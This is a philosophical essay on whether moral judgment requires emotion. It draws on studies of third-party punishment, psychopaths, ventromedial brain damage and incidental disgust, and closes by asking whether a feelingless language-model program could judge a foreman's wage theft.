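Envy could also explain the punishment. C has less than A whenever A gives less than half, and exactly as much when A shares equally. Each point that C spends closes the gap between them by two. So a witness who didn't care about B, but hated having less than A, could punish in the same pattern as one who was angry about how A treated B. Fehr and Fischbacher themselves note that we would expect this punishment if, as one theory holds, people pay to reduce differences between their own income and other people's. If C started with 150 points, he would have no reason to envy A, and we could see whether he still punished.

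The psychologists Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough argued in 2013 that features of earlier experiments had made people look more altruistic than they are. In their own experiment, designed to avoid these features, victims of unfairness punished the wrongdoer but witnesses didn't. Arini, Wiggs and Kenward (2021), in *Motivations for children's third party punishment*, take the study to show that witnesses are motivated more by envy of the wrongdoer's higher payoff than by moral anger.

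One of the artefacts comes from asking people to imagine an unfair act. In their game, Fehr and Fischbacher had C say in advance how much he would deduct for each gift A might make. They worried that this might weaken C's emotions, since he was only contemplating unfairness. Pedersen and his colleagues suspected the opposite, that people who imagine an unfair act expect to be angrier than they would really be. If so, Westermarck's substitution test has a practical weakness. When Ana predicts whether she would still be angry as a passenger on the bus, she may overestimate how much she would care.

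Envy doesn't explain every case. The stranger on the bus may well earn more than the foreman made by keeping Ana's wages, and the children with the puppets weren't depriving anyone of an advantage. But a witness who pays to punish may be envious rather than indignant, even when the punishment fits the offence as closely as it does in the table.

Fear could have a similar effect. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* (2026) discusses the idea that bystanders punish because they think they could be the next victims. A passenger who works on another building site has reason to want foremen to pay what they owe. Her anger would be disinterested only if she would feel it just as much after she had retired.

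### Whose injuries make people angry?

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues looked for moral outrage by measuring anger directly. Their 2007 study of unfairness distinguished personal anger, empathic anger and moral outrage. Participants reported anger mainly when the unfair treatment harmed them or someone they had come to feel for. Breaking the standard of fairness produced little anger by itself. Their 2009 study found anger at torture mainly when the victim belonged to the participants' own nation. Apparent moral outrage at torture may therefore be anger at harm to one's own group.

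This seriously challenges the idea that people are often angry at a wrong as a wrong, whoever suffered it. It is less of a challenge to Smith and Westermarck. Smith's spectator has to imagine being the victim before she gets angry, and a reader who skims a report about a stranger may not have done so. Westermarck would expect people to be angrier on behalf of those they care about. But both need people to be capable of anger on behalf of those outside their circle, and Westermarck's test requires that they would still be angry if the victim had a different nationality. The anger that Batson found at torture would often fail this test. It could still meet Westermarck's lower standard if the angry person sincerely believed that she would feel the same about any victim.

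Self-reports can also miss weak anger. Someone who reads about an injustice in a laboratory, and can't do anything about it, may judge it wrong but feel only slight irritation, which she doesn't mention. Westermarck could say that she has a tendency to feel anger, but that what she read was too mild to arouse it. That reply works only if stronger cases do arouse anger, and Batson chose torture because it should have been strong enough.

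Experiments in which witnesses can act give somewhat more support to the idea that people feel anger on behalf of strangers. In *Severity over source* (2026), participants could steal up to 15 points, and others could spend their own points to punish them. Out of a possible seven points, victims spent an average of 2.40 and bystanders 2.05. Both groups spent more when the thief had stolen more, and the link was slightly stronger for victims. This fits Butler's view that bystanders feel the same anger as victims, only less strongly. The results don't rule out envy, though, since a thief who steals more also ends up richer.

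### What anger evolved to do and what angry people want

Some accounts of third-party punishment seem to imply that a bystander's anger is selfish after all. Jillian Jordan, who had led the study of the blue and yellow teams, proposed with other colleagues in 2016 that people punish on behalf of others because doing so signals that they can be trusted. Someone who pays to punish a cheat probably isn't one herself, so others will want to deal with her. *Both Loved and Feared* reports that people see third-party punishers as both formidable and likeable, but argues that mainly dominant individuals can gain these benefits, because they face less risk of retaliation. According to Arini and colleagues, a 2007 experiment by Kurzban and others found that witnesses spent more on punishment when they knew that others would hear of it.

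Why people evolved an emotion is a separate question from what they want when they feel it. People like sweet things because sugar helped keep their ancestors alive, but a man who puts artificial sweetener in his coffee wants the taste, even when he knows it has no calories. Similarly, anger at wrongs done to others may have spread because it made the angry person look trustworthy, while the angry person wants only to see the foreman punished for what he did. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues make the same distinction about chimpanzees. Arbitrators may benefit from a stable group in the long run and still step in without any selfish motive.

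To find out what people want from punishment, we can remove a benefit and see whether they still punish, as with the sweetener. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* removed deterrence. One player entrusted money to another, who sent back half of it, a quarter or nothing. A witness could then punish the second player, either openly or without his ever finding out. Hidden punishment couldn't change his behaviour, but witnesses were still more likely to use it after unfair returns than fair ones, although the difference in the amounts they spent was only borderline. They punished more often and more heavily when the punishment was open. So they seem to have wanted both to deter the offender and, as Westermarck would have expected, to make him suffer for what he had done.

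Hiding the punishment from the offender doesn't rule out envy as a motive, since he still ends up with less. It doesn't rule out concern for reputation either, because people may bring habits into an anonymous experiment from ordinary life, where someone usually finds out. But if the witness has a habit of getting angry at cheats and keeps it when she gains nothing by it, her anger is still disinterested, because it doesn't depend on her own gain, however the habit began.

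Researchers disagree about why people punish on behalf of strangers. *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* claims that neither signalling nor the other leading theories can explain it, and favours the idea that groups with this custom did better than groups without it. *Immoralistic Chimps*, a comment on Riedl's experiment, calls it "a continuing mystery" why humans do it. The signalling theory suggests a reason why chimpanzees might not. *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* found that chimpanzees helped and stole at the same rate whether or not another chimpanzee was watching. If they gain little from looking trustworthy, they would have been less likely to evolve anger at those who steal from others.

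The audience effect is harder to interpret, because witnesses who spend more when others are watching may be angrier, or they may be equally angry but find it more worthwhile to act. The stranger on the bus can be sincerely indignant and still say nothing until another passenger is watching. Her anger would not be disinterested if it disappeared whenever she had nothing to gain from it. To test this, an experimenter would have to measure what she feels when she is alone as well as what she is willing to pay in front of others.

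## Can a person judge something wrong without feeling anything?

The stranger on the bus is angry about Ana's wages. According to the necessity claim, she couldn't judge that the foreman did wrong without this anger, or at least a disposition to feel it. Psychologists have tested this claim by studying people whose feelings are weaker than normal, mainly psychopaths and patients with damage to part of the front of the brain. They have also tried giving ordinary people an extra feeling to see whether their verdicts change.

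### Hitting a child and talking in class

Psychopathy is a personality disorder. Psychopaths can be charming, but they feel little empathy or guilt, lie easily and act on impulse. They still have emotions, and many lose their temper quickly when someone provokes them.

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair investigated whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. He used a task designed by other psychologists for children, which Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*. Even three-year-olds say that a pupil may talk in class if the teacher permits it, but that no teacher can make it all right to hit someone or pull their hair. They think an authority can cancel a convention but not a moral rule.

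Blair told stories like these to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British high-security hospitals. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopaths generally didn't, and were less likely to mention the victim when explaining why an act was bad. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. Most children find another child's distress upsetting and so come to see hitting as bad in itself. A child who isn't upset by it learns only that adults forbid hitting, as they forbid talking in class.

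The psychopaths' mistakes don't quite fit this explanation. If all rules were mere conventions to them, they should have said that a teacher could permit hitting. Instead, they tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had reformed. That is plausible, but if they condemned everything because they hoped to be released, we can't learn from their answers what they really thought.

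Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the task so that prison inmates could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 inmates that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify those acts. An inmate's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, although some components of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

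This removes much of the support that Blair's small study gave the necessity claim, but it doesn't refute the claim. An inmate could sort the list correctly by working out how other people would sort it, so researchers have to ask separately about people's own judgments and their knowledge of other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers judged moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits only misunderstood what society thinks, their traits should have had the same effect on both answers. The results suggest that they differ from other people both in how well they understand society's standards and in what they accept themselves.

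### A weak correlation

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, combined results from 27 samples totaling 4,376 participants. They left out Blair's task and looked at two others. In the first, participants decide whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train. In the second, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, they rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife. Participants score high for favoring reasons about rights or principles and low for favoring reasons about self-interest.

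Overall, psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the ranking tasks, though the 0.10 could easily be due to chance. Individual samples ranged from -0.41 to 0.67. Published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, so even the small overall correlation may be too high.

Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence against the popular view that psychopaths have a sweeping moral deficit. It is less relevant to the necessity claim, because most of the samples consisted of students or other members of the public, few of whom can have lacked normal emotions. Even a strong correlation with answers to the dilemmas wouldn't have settled the matter. The researchers counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the unusual answer, but a utilitarian philosopher might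 give the same answer and mean it as a moral judgment.

These tests may also cover the wrong kinds of act. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. They found that psychopathic traits clearly affected judgments about frightening people but had very little effect on judgments about physically hurting them. So a psychopathic labour officer might readily condemn the foreman for keeping the pay, because there is a rule against it, but see little wrong with his frightening Ana by saying that people who complain tend to have accidents.

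That supports a sentimentalist to some extent. But the officer might also fail because he doesn't realise how frightened Ana is, which would be a problem of understanding, as Eggers suggested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Heidi Maibom, and May after her, blame psychopaths' problems with moral judgment on defects of reasoning rather than emotion. Psychopaths tend to have both defects, so it is hard to tell from them alone which one matters.

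### Six patients with brain damage

People who suffer damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the middle of the forehead, usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. They seem a better test than psychopaths of whether moral judgment requires feeling, because their reasoning is largely intact.

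Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six such patients, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The scenarios ended with questions of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" All six patients had abnormally weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures. A psychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired.

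| Kind of scenario | Example | How the patients answered |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral (18) | | Much like the others |
| Moral, without direct personal harm (11) | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much like the others |
| Direct personal harm, low conflict (8) | Abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All six said no every time, as almost everybody did |
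| Direct personal harm, high conflict (13) | Smothering one's baby to save a number of people | They said yes far more often than the others |

In the last row, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants. If a healthy participant had an even chance of saying yes, a patient's chance would be about 82%. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients relied on two rules they had learned, to save as many people as possible and not to harm anyone. Where the rules conflict, most people's horror at the act makes them more likely to say no, but the patients felt less horror.

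The researchers say their results support a necessary role for emotion in the high-conflict judgments. But the patients also gave answers, so emotion was at most necessary for giving the *usual* answer. The low-conflict scenarios are more of a problem for sentimentalists. Healthy people rated these acts as emotionally upsetting as the high-conflict ones, yet patients who felt little guilt or empathy still rejected them without exception.

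The patients may also have been asked the wrong question, since somebody can say that she *would* smother the baby without thinking it right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether they would do such things and whether it was acceptable to do them. Psychopathic traits predicted answers to the first question but not to the second. If the same is true of brain damage, the patients' unusual answers may reflect what they would choose more than what they consider wrong.

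*Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) later found a different difficulty in these patients, who judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people did. Suppose the foreman had tried to keep Ana's pay but the bank had sent it to her by mistake. The stranger would still blame him for trying, while a patient might see little to object to because Ana had her money. If resentment responds to ill will, as Strawson thought, people with weakened emotions might well overlook ill will that did no damage. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, offers an explanation that relies less on emotion, which is that the patients have trouble taking account of anything outside their present experience, including what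 another person intended.

These patients still have some of the emotions that Smith and Westermarck wrote about. Koenigs and colleagues mention an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers unusually often, apparently because they got angrier than other people. So they seem to resent injuries to themselves at least as much as anyone else does, and to have lost mainly their concern for others.

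They had also had normal emotions until adulthood, so emotion could have helped them learn the morality they now apply without it. People who suffer the damage early in life are therefore more revealing. In 1999 the neuroscientist Steven Anderson and his colleagues described two adults who had damaged the region before they were sixteen months old. Both had trouble with moral reasoning as well as behaviour, unlike patients who suffer the damage as adults. This suggests that emotion may help people learn morality even if they can later manage with less of it, although two people are not much evidence.

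### Bitter drinks

If feelings produce moral judgments, adding a feeling should make judgments harsher, and several experimenters reported that it did. They had people judge others' conduct in conditions such as a foul-smelling room or after watching a disgusting film. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation. When Landy and Goodwin allowed for journals' preference for striking results, the effect disappeared.

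Disgust had seemed to affect moral judgment most when it came from tastes and smells. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and those who had the bitter drink condemned misdeeds more severely. Eric Ghelfi and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 1,137 people in 11 samples and found no reliable evidence that the bitter drink made moral judgments harsher.

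In *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* (*Thinking and Reasoning*, 2019), William McAuliffe reviewed this and other research, covering anger, sympathy and guilt as well as disgust. He found little evidence that emotions cause or constitute moral judgments, though they often accompany them. He concluded that people reliably feel emotions only when conduct affects their own welfare or that of people they value, much as Batson found in his studies of unfairness and torture. McAuliffe thinks psychologists should give up sentimentalism and study how people reason about harm and welfare.

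His argument is strong against anyone who thinks the stranger must feel something when she condemns the foreman, since people evidently judge a great deal of conduct that doesn't move them. The failure of the disgust experiments is less relevant, because they tested feelings unrelated to the act being judged. Kauppinen points out that weak effects of such feelings count for little against most sentimentalists, who are concerned with emotional responses to the act itself. Smith, for example, never claimed that a bad taste in the mouth would make the spectator judge the foreman more harshly.

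The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument for sentimentalism. Apes get angry about many of the same things people condemn. Sentimentalists can explain this by saying that our condemnation grew out of such anger, but for rationalists it seems to be a coincidence. I don't think this is a serious problem for rationalists, because theft and violence are harmful, and we would expect both natural selection and reason to turn people against them.

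### Prinz on dispositions and Nichols on rules

Prinz can accept that people often judge without feeling. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), he says that somebody who thinks stealing is wrong has a sentiment about it, by which he means a disposition to feel certain emotions. She tends to feel guilty if she steals and angry if somebody else does. She has this sentiment even when she is asleep or calmly telling a child that stealing is wrong. Westermarck said something similar about tendencies to feel.

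Prinz supports this by imagining a man who knows that killing reduces the amount of happiness in the world and that nobody could consistently want everyone to kill. The man knows every other fact of this kind too, but he isn't disposed to feel bad about killing. Prinz thinks that this man doesn't yet regard killing as wrong, and that if he says he does, he is either confused or insincere. A rationalist would disagree. If the man has sincerely concluded that nobody may kill, it isn't obvious what more he needs in order to judge killing wrong.

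Shaun Nichols thinks moral judgment depends on both feelings and rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people have a general ability to follow rules, and that they also dislike certain things, such as other people's suffering, independently of any rule. When a rule forbids something people already dislike, he calls it affect-backed, and people think breaking it would be wrong whatever anyone told them. Other rules remain conventions. So the stranger can apply the rule against cheating workers without any anger, because feeling has already made that rule more than a convention.

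In a 2002 paper, Nichols tested this by asking people about a man at a dinner party who spits in his glass of water before drinking from it. This harms nobody else, but people find it disgusting. Most participants said it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Children judge hitting the same way. Participants who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide. This fits Nichols's theory well, although easily disgusted people may differ from others in other ways that explain their answers.

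Research on psychopaths was also important support for the theory, because they seemed to know the rules but not to see what was special about moral ones. If Aharoni and colleagues are right that overall psychopathy scores don't predict whether people can draw the distinction, Nichols loses some of that support. He also has to say what happens when someone learns a rule's special status from other people. Parents tell children not to hit, and also that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. A child who felt nothing about hitting could learn both.

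### What would count against the dispositional version?

A person can be disposed to feel guilty without ever doing anything to feel guilty about, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. So examples of people making moral judgments calmly can't refute Prinz, however many there are. But if a sentimentalist insists that everyone who makes a moral judgment must have the disposition, because no one could make the judgment without it, then nothing could count against the theory. To test it, we need evidence of the disposition that doesn't rely on the judgment itself.

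Koenigs and colleagues partly did this by measuring their patients' bodily reactions and asking relatives about their emotions. Suppose we examine a labour officer in the same way. We show her cruel acts and ask people who know her how she reacts when someone cheats her, when someone cheats a stranger, and when she has hurt someone herself. She shows no sign of anger, guilt or pity in any of these cases, and she never has, even as a child.

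Next we test how she judges. She should be able to judge new cases that nobody has labelled for her, and explain what makes them wrong. She should distinguish the foreman who kept Ana's pay to cheat her from one who kept it because a court ordered him to. She should also still judge it wrong to cheat timid workers after a manager tells her that it's fine in this office. If she could do all of this, and her verdicts affected what she did, I think we would have good reason to reject the dispositional version. None of the studies of psychopaths or brain-damaged patients has found anyone like her. The people they tested had lost some emotions but kept others, above all anger on their own behalf.

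We could also look for ordinary people who judge an act wrong before they have any tendency to feel bad about it. Someone might read and accept an argument that it is wrong to buy clothes from factories that underpay their workers, but go on buying the clothes for months before she feels any guilt. If she already thought it was wrong when she finished reading, her judgment came before the disposition to feel. Prinz could reply that she was always disposed to feel bad about exploiting people, and only learned from the argument that she was doing it. To rule that out, we would have to find someone who accepted a moral principle unrelated to any feelings she already had, and such people may be rare.

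### Judgments in inverted commas

Even if the unfeeling officer gave all the right answers, a sentimentalist could say that the officer didn't mean by them what other people mean. R. M. Hare described this possibility in *The Language of Morals* (1952). When someone says "I ought to call on the neighbours", he may only mean that people in his society expect it. Hare calls this an "inverted commas" use, because the speaker is in effect quoting what others call a duty. He is stating a fact about his society and could add, without contradicting himself, that he sees no reason to go.

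Prinz thinks that when psychopaths call killing wrong, they mean roughly that it is against the law or that other people call it wrong. This would explain how the inmates in Aharoni's study sorted the list as well as they did, since they only needed to know how others use the word "wrong".

A theorist could put inverted commas round any judgment that doesn't fit the theory, so we need some evidence that a speaker is only quoting. One good test is whether she ever disagrees with the people she is supposedly quoting. If everyone in the officer's town thinks it is fine to cheat timid workers, she can't be reporting local opinion when she says it is wrong. She might be quoting some other group, such as the people who wrote her textbooks. But if she criticises them too, and gives reasons they haven't given, it is hard to say whose opinion she could be repeating.

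Hare's view gives sentimentalists little support. He also distinguishes a genuine judgment that I ought to do something from a report that I have a feeling that I ought to. A man brought up to visit his neighbours may feel guilty about staying at home even though he thinks there is nothing wrong with it. For Hare, a judgment is genuine because the speaker accepts a prescription that applies to himself, and this requires no particular emotion.

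Most people may be more willing than Prinz to say that psychopaths understand right and wrong. In "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002), Nichols reports telling students about a criminal who feels nothing when he hurts people and says he knows it is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the students said that he really understands that hurting others is morally wrong. The survey shows only how students use the word "understand", but it is some evidence that the ordinary idea of a moral judgment doesn't include caring.

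### Must a sincere judgment motivate?

The criminal in Nichols's story would be impossible if a sincere moral judgment always gave a person some motivation to act on it. Philosophers call this view internalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the best-known argument from internalism to the conclusion that moral judgments aren't just beliefs. On this argument, moral judgments motivate by their nature, at least to some degree, but beliefs by themselves don't, because a belief only represents how things are. Someone who believes that her car has broken down does nothing about it unless she wants it to work. So a moral judgment must contain something like a desire.

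The philosopher David Brink rejected the first step because we can imagine an amoralist, somebody who recognises what morality requires but is completely indifferent to it. An internalist can reply that the amoralist's judgments are in inverted commas. Michael Smith (no relation to Adam Smith) defended this reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with an analogy. Somebody blind from birth might use a machine that let her name the colour of every object correctly. People would still disagree about whether she had the concept of red, and her perfect record wouldn't settle it. Michael Smith thinks the same is true of an amoralist who uses "wrong" correctly. The analogy is a fair reason not to treat correct answers as decisive, but it doesn't show that either the blind woman or the amoralist lacks the concept in question.

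Depression is a more familiar problem. A woman who has cared for her sick uncle for years may become so depressed that she has no inclination to visit him, yet still think she ought to. It would be odd to say that her belief has changed or that she is now only reporting what other people think. Most internalists therefore hold only that a moral judgment motivates a person who is in a normal state or thinking rationally. This is more believable, but it makes it harder to deny that the unfeeling officer makes moral judgments, because anyone who denies it has to explain why her condition prevents her from judging when depression doesn't.

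Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with ventromedial damage make moral judgments without being motivated by them. They know what is right and say so, but their bodies show no sign of the usual response, and they often behave badly. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the patients mostly do well when they judge imaginary cases in a laboratory. It is less clear that, in real situations, they judge "I ought to do this now" and feel no pull to do it. They may not make the judgment at all until someone asks them. A similar doubt applies to psychopaths. Marshall and colleagues report Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's suggestion that psychopaths understand moral principles but don't care about them. However, a written test shows only that they can recognise the principles.

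Even if internalism were true, it wouldn't prove that people need emotions to make moral judgments. Allan Gibbard, who accepts the link between moral judgment and motivation, has treated normative judgments as plans for what to do in various situations. The officer might have a settled plan never to cheat anyone, and keep to it without warmth, guilt or indignation. She would still be motivated, as internalism requires. A sentimentalist would need a further argument that such plans aren't enough for moral judgment.

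### Why an aversion is not yet a judgment

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines creatures that natural selection has made kind. They are fond of one another and find the thought of killing one another repugnant, so they hardly ever do it. Joyce says they have an inhibition against killing but don't yet think of it as prohibited, or *wrong*. To make a moral judgment, they would have to think that they mustn't kill even if they wanted to, and that someone who did kill would have done what was forbidden and would deserve some kind of hostile response.

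The difference between disliking something and judging it wrong shows when the aversion goes away. If someone who dislikes cabbage takes a pill that makes him enjoy it, he has no reason left to avoid it. But suppose a foreman finds the idea of cheating workers distasteful and takes a pill that removes the distaste. If he thought cheating was wrong, he has to believe it is still wrong after taking the pill. If distaste was all he had, he can start withholding his workers' wages without going against anything he believed.

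Joyce's argument counts against the sufficiency claim, and it is also a problem for Prinz if a sentiment is only a tendency to have unpleasant feelings. Prinz can reply that guilt and anger are more than unpleasant, because they involve blame. But if blaming somebody already means thinking that he did something forbidden, these emotions already include the concept of a prohibition, and Prinz hasn't used them to explain it. Nichols has less difficulty here, because on his theory the prohibition comes from the rule, and the feeling only changes what kind of rule people take it to be.

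The argument doesn't refute the necessity claim, because a person might need both the concept and the feeling. But it implies that, to judge that the foreman acted wrongly, the officer who feels nothing has to think that he had no right to keep Ana's pay, and that this would be so even if he enjoyed it and nobody in town objected. Joyce thinks that when people call something wrong, they normally express a belief and their acceptance of a standard, and the officer can accept a standard by holding herself and others to it. If she does all this, a sentimentalist can still insist that her verdict isn't a moral judgment, but he would have to say what feelings would add besides making it matter to her in a different way.

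## Could a system that feels nothing make a moral judgment?

Psychologists haven't found a labour officer who has never felt anger, guilt or pity, but programmers may be able to build something like her. Suppose the labour office replaces its old program with one built on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text will continue. Suppose also that the new program feels nothing. The office gives it Ana's timesheet, her contract and a rambling statement from the foreman. The program writes that the foreman had no right to keep the money, and that picking on a worker who couldn't complain made it worse.

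The case against calling this a moral judgment has three premises:

1. Nobody makes a moral judgment without having a moral emotion, or at least a disposition to have one.
2. Nothing has an emotion, or a disposition to have one, unless it can feel.
3. The program can't feel anything.
4. So the program doesn't make moral judgments.

Anyone who thinks the program has judged the foreman must reject at least one of the premises. But someone who rejects a premise can still deny that the program has judged the foreman, because some philosophers have reasons unrelated to emotion for denying that machines make judgments.

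The argument is about whether the program can make moral judgments, not whether it is responsible for what it does or has moral status, meaning that we could wrong it. Ana's six-year-old niece can judge that the foreman did wrong, though no court would hold her responsible for much. A dog has moral status even though it doesn't make moral judgments. If the program wrongly rejects a claim, the worker will want to know who has to answer for it. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics think it must always be a human being. Those critics could be right even if the program makes moral judgments. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also separate these questions in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of moral tests for language models. When they say what a model ought to do, they mean that a failure could justify blaming its user or developer.

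### Does the program really feel nothing?

In *Moral zombies* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz defends the third premise. She admits she can't prove that algorithms have no feelings, but says she can't prove that rocks have none either. She argues that algorithms resemble people only in some of the tasks they perform, and that feeling may require a living body, with a heart that races and skin that sweats. She therefore thinks anyone who says algorithms feel has to provide the evidence.

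This is a reasonable presumption, but it depends partly on machines being able to do few human tasks, and they can do many more now than in 2021. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, see no sign that scientists and philosophers will soon agree about machine consciousness, and ask instead what a system could do without it. We can do the same here and assume that the third premise is true of the labour office's program.

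### Must a judge know what pain is like?

Véliz also argues, without relying on a premise about emotion, that a system that feels nothing is not a moral agent. In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends as people do, but feel no empathy or remorse. She thinks they would have moral effects, as hurricanes do, but would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are much like them.

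One of Véliz's reasons is that nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without having felt pain. The program has processed thousands of descriptions of people who couldn't pay their rent, but it has never feared eviction. Her argument has some force, because sympathy can feel empty when it comes from someone who has no idea what you are going through. Still, a few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can surely tell that torture is wrong. Véliz could answer that they have suffered in other ways. But then a judge doesn't need to have felt the particular harm she is judging, and she must have learned how bad it is from other people. It is less obvious, then, why they couldn't tell the program too.

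Véliz's other argument is that information isn't enough. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy groceries and carries them for her. Véliz says that the woman's aching arms aren't a *reason* for the robot, because a reason is something that matters to us, and nothing matters to the robot, which has only an instruction. Its "values" are items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently.

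Véliz uses this to reject a distinction made by the philosopher James Moor. Moor separated machines that can identify ethical problems and work out answers for themselves from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will. Véliz thinks only full ethical agents could do what Moor says the first kind does.

The contrast between reasons and instructions fits the algorithms Véliz discusses, such as those that find customers for worthless college courses, but it fits the new program less well. Nobody at the labour office wrote an instruction about court orders, yet if a clerk adds a court order to Ana's file, the program withdraws its verdict and generates an explanation that the foreman had no choice. From outside, this looks like responding to a reason. Véliz could reply that the developers' training is only a complicated way of giving instructions, and that the court order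 still doesn't *matter* to the program.

Véliz's argument then rests on the claim that a consideration can be a reason only for someone who cares about it. The depressed woman who thinks she ought to visit her uncle is a partial counterexample, because she still recognises a reason that no longer moves her. But she cared about him for years, unlike the program, which has never cared about anyone. Véliz is also mainly discussing what it takes to *act* for moral reasons. Even if she is right about the robot with the groceries, a system might need less to recognise that the foreman did wrong.

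### Emotions that nobody feels

The second premise seems obvious if we think of emotions as feelings, but some theories define mental states by what they do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe such a dispute about desire. Some philosophers think that wanting something includes being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. Others think it is enough to be disposed to bring it about, and a system without feelings could have that disposition.

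We could treat resentment in the same way. Suppose a system has an internal state that makes it blame the foreman, demand an apology from him, and relent when it finds out about the court order. On the second kind of theory, this state might be resentment even if the system didn't feel it, and the argument against machines would fail at the second premise. But this reply would create a serious problem for sentimentalists. Rationalists can also accept that judges have states that lead them to blame people, so if those states needn't involve any feeling, it is hard to say what the two sides still disagree about.

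The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh suggested in "Moral appearances" (2010) that it may not matter in practice whether a machine's emotions are real. He accepted that robots lacked feelings, and he worried that a robot that merely followed rules would be like a psychopath. But we never see other people's feelings directly, and we treat them as moral beings because of their faces, voices and behaviour. He thought that if a robot learned to imitate emotion well enough, we could admit it to our moral life as something "quasi-moral".

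Coeckelbergh is right that Ana can't directly observe what a human officer feels. But when the officer winces at her story, Ana has good evidence of sympathy, because such expressions usually accompany the feeling in creatures with similar bodies and upbringings. Developers can train a system to produce the expression alone, and then it is no longer evidence of sympathy. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. They point out that even the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. "The program says that the foreman did wrong" likewise suggests that the program is a judge, without any argument that it is one.

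People can also find a machine's moral comments good without mistaking it for a person. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a 2024 experiment, participants compared moral evaluations by people and by a language model. They rated the model's evaluations higher in quality, especially for acts that harmed someone, but could still tell which ones it had produced. So Coeckelbergh may be right about what people will accept from a machine, but we can't determine whether its comments are moral judgments by finding out how convincing they are.

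### Morality without minds

Rationalists reject the first premise, the necessity claim, for people as well as for machines. Some philosophers have argued that machines don't need minds or feelings to be moral agents.

In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. They considered such an agent moral if it could cause moral good or evil, and called the result "mind-less morality". They didn't conclude that we should blame these agents, because they thought something could be the source of an evil without being responsible for it.

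Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. Floridi and Sanders can answer that tornadoes don't adapt their rules, but a bank's payment software might. If the software learned to delay small transfers and Ana's rent payment bounced as a result, it would have harmed her, and they could call it a moral agent. But nobody would say that it had formed an opinion about whether Ana deserved her money. Their definition covers things that do good or harm, so accepting it doesn't show that any of those things can make a moral judgment.

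Howells-Whitaker and Lazar address moral judgment more directly. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that a person, for political purposes, is anyone with two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand, apply, and act from principles of justice. The other is the capacity to form and pursue a conception of one's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system without feelings could have both, although they don't think any present system does.

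Understanding and applying principles are the parts of the sense of justice that matter most for judging. Rawls expected ordinary citizens to know the principles and work out whether a given policy violates them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think neither ability requires a particular experience, and that we could test a machine for both much as we test people.

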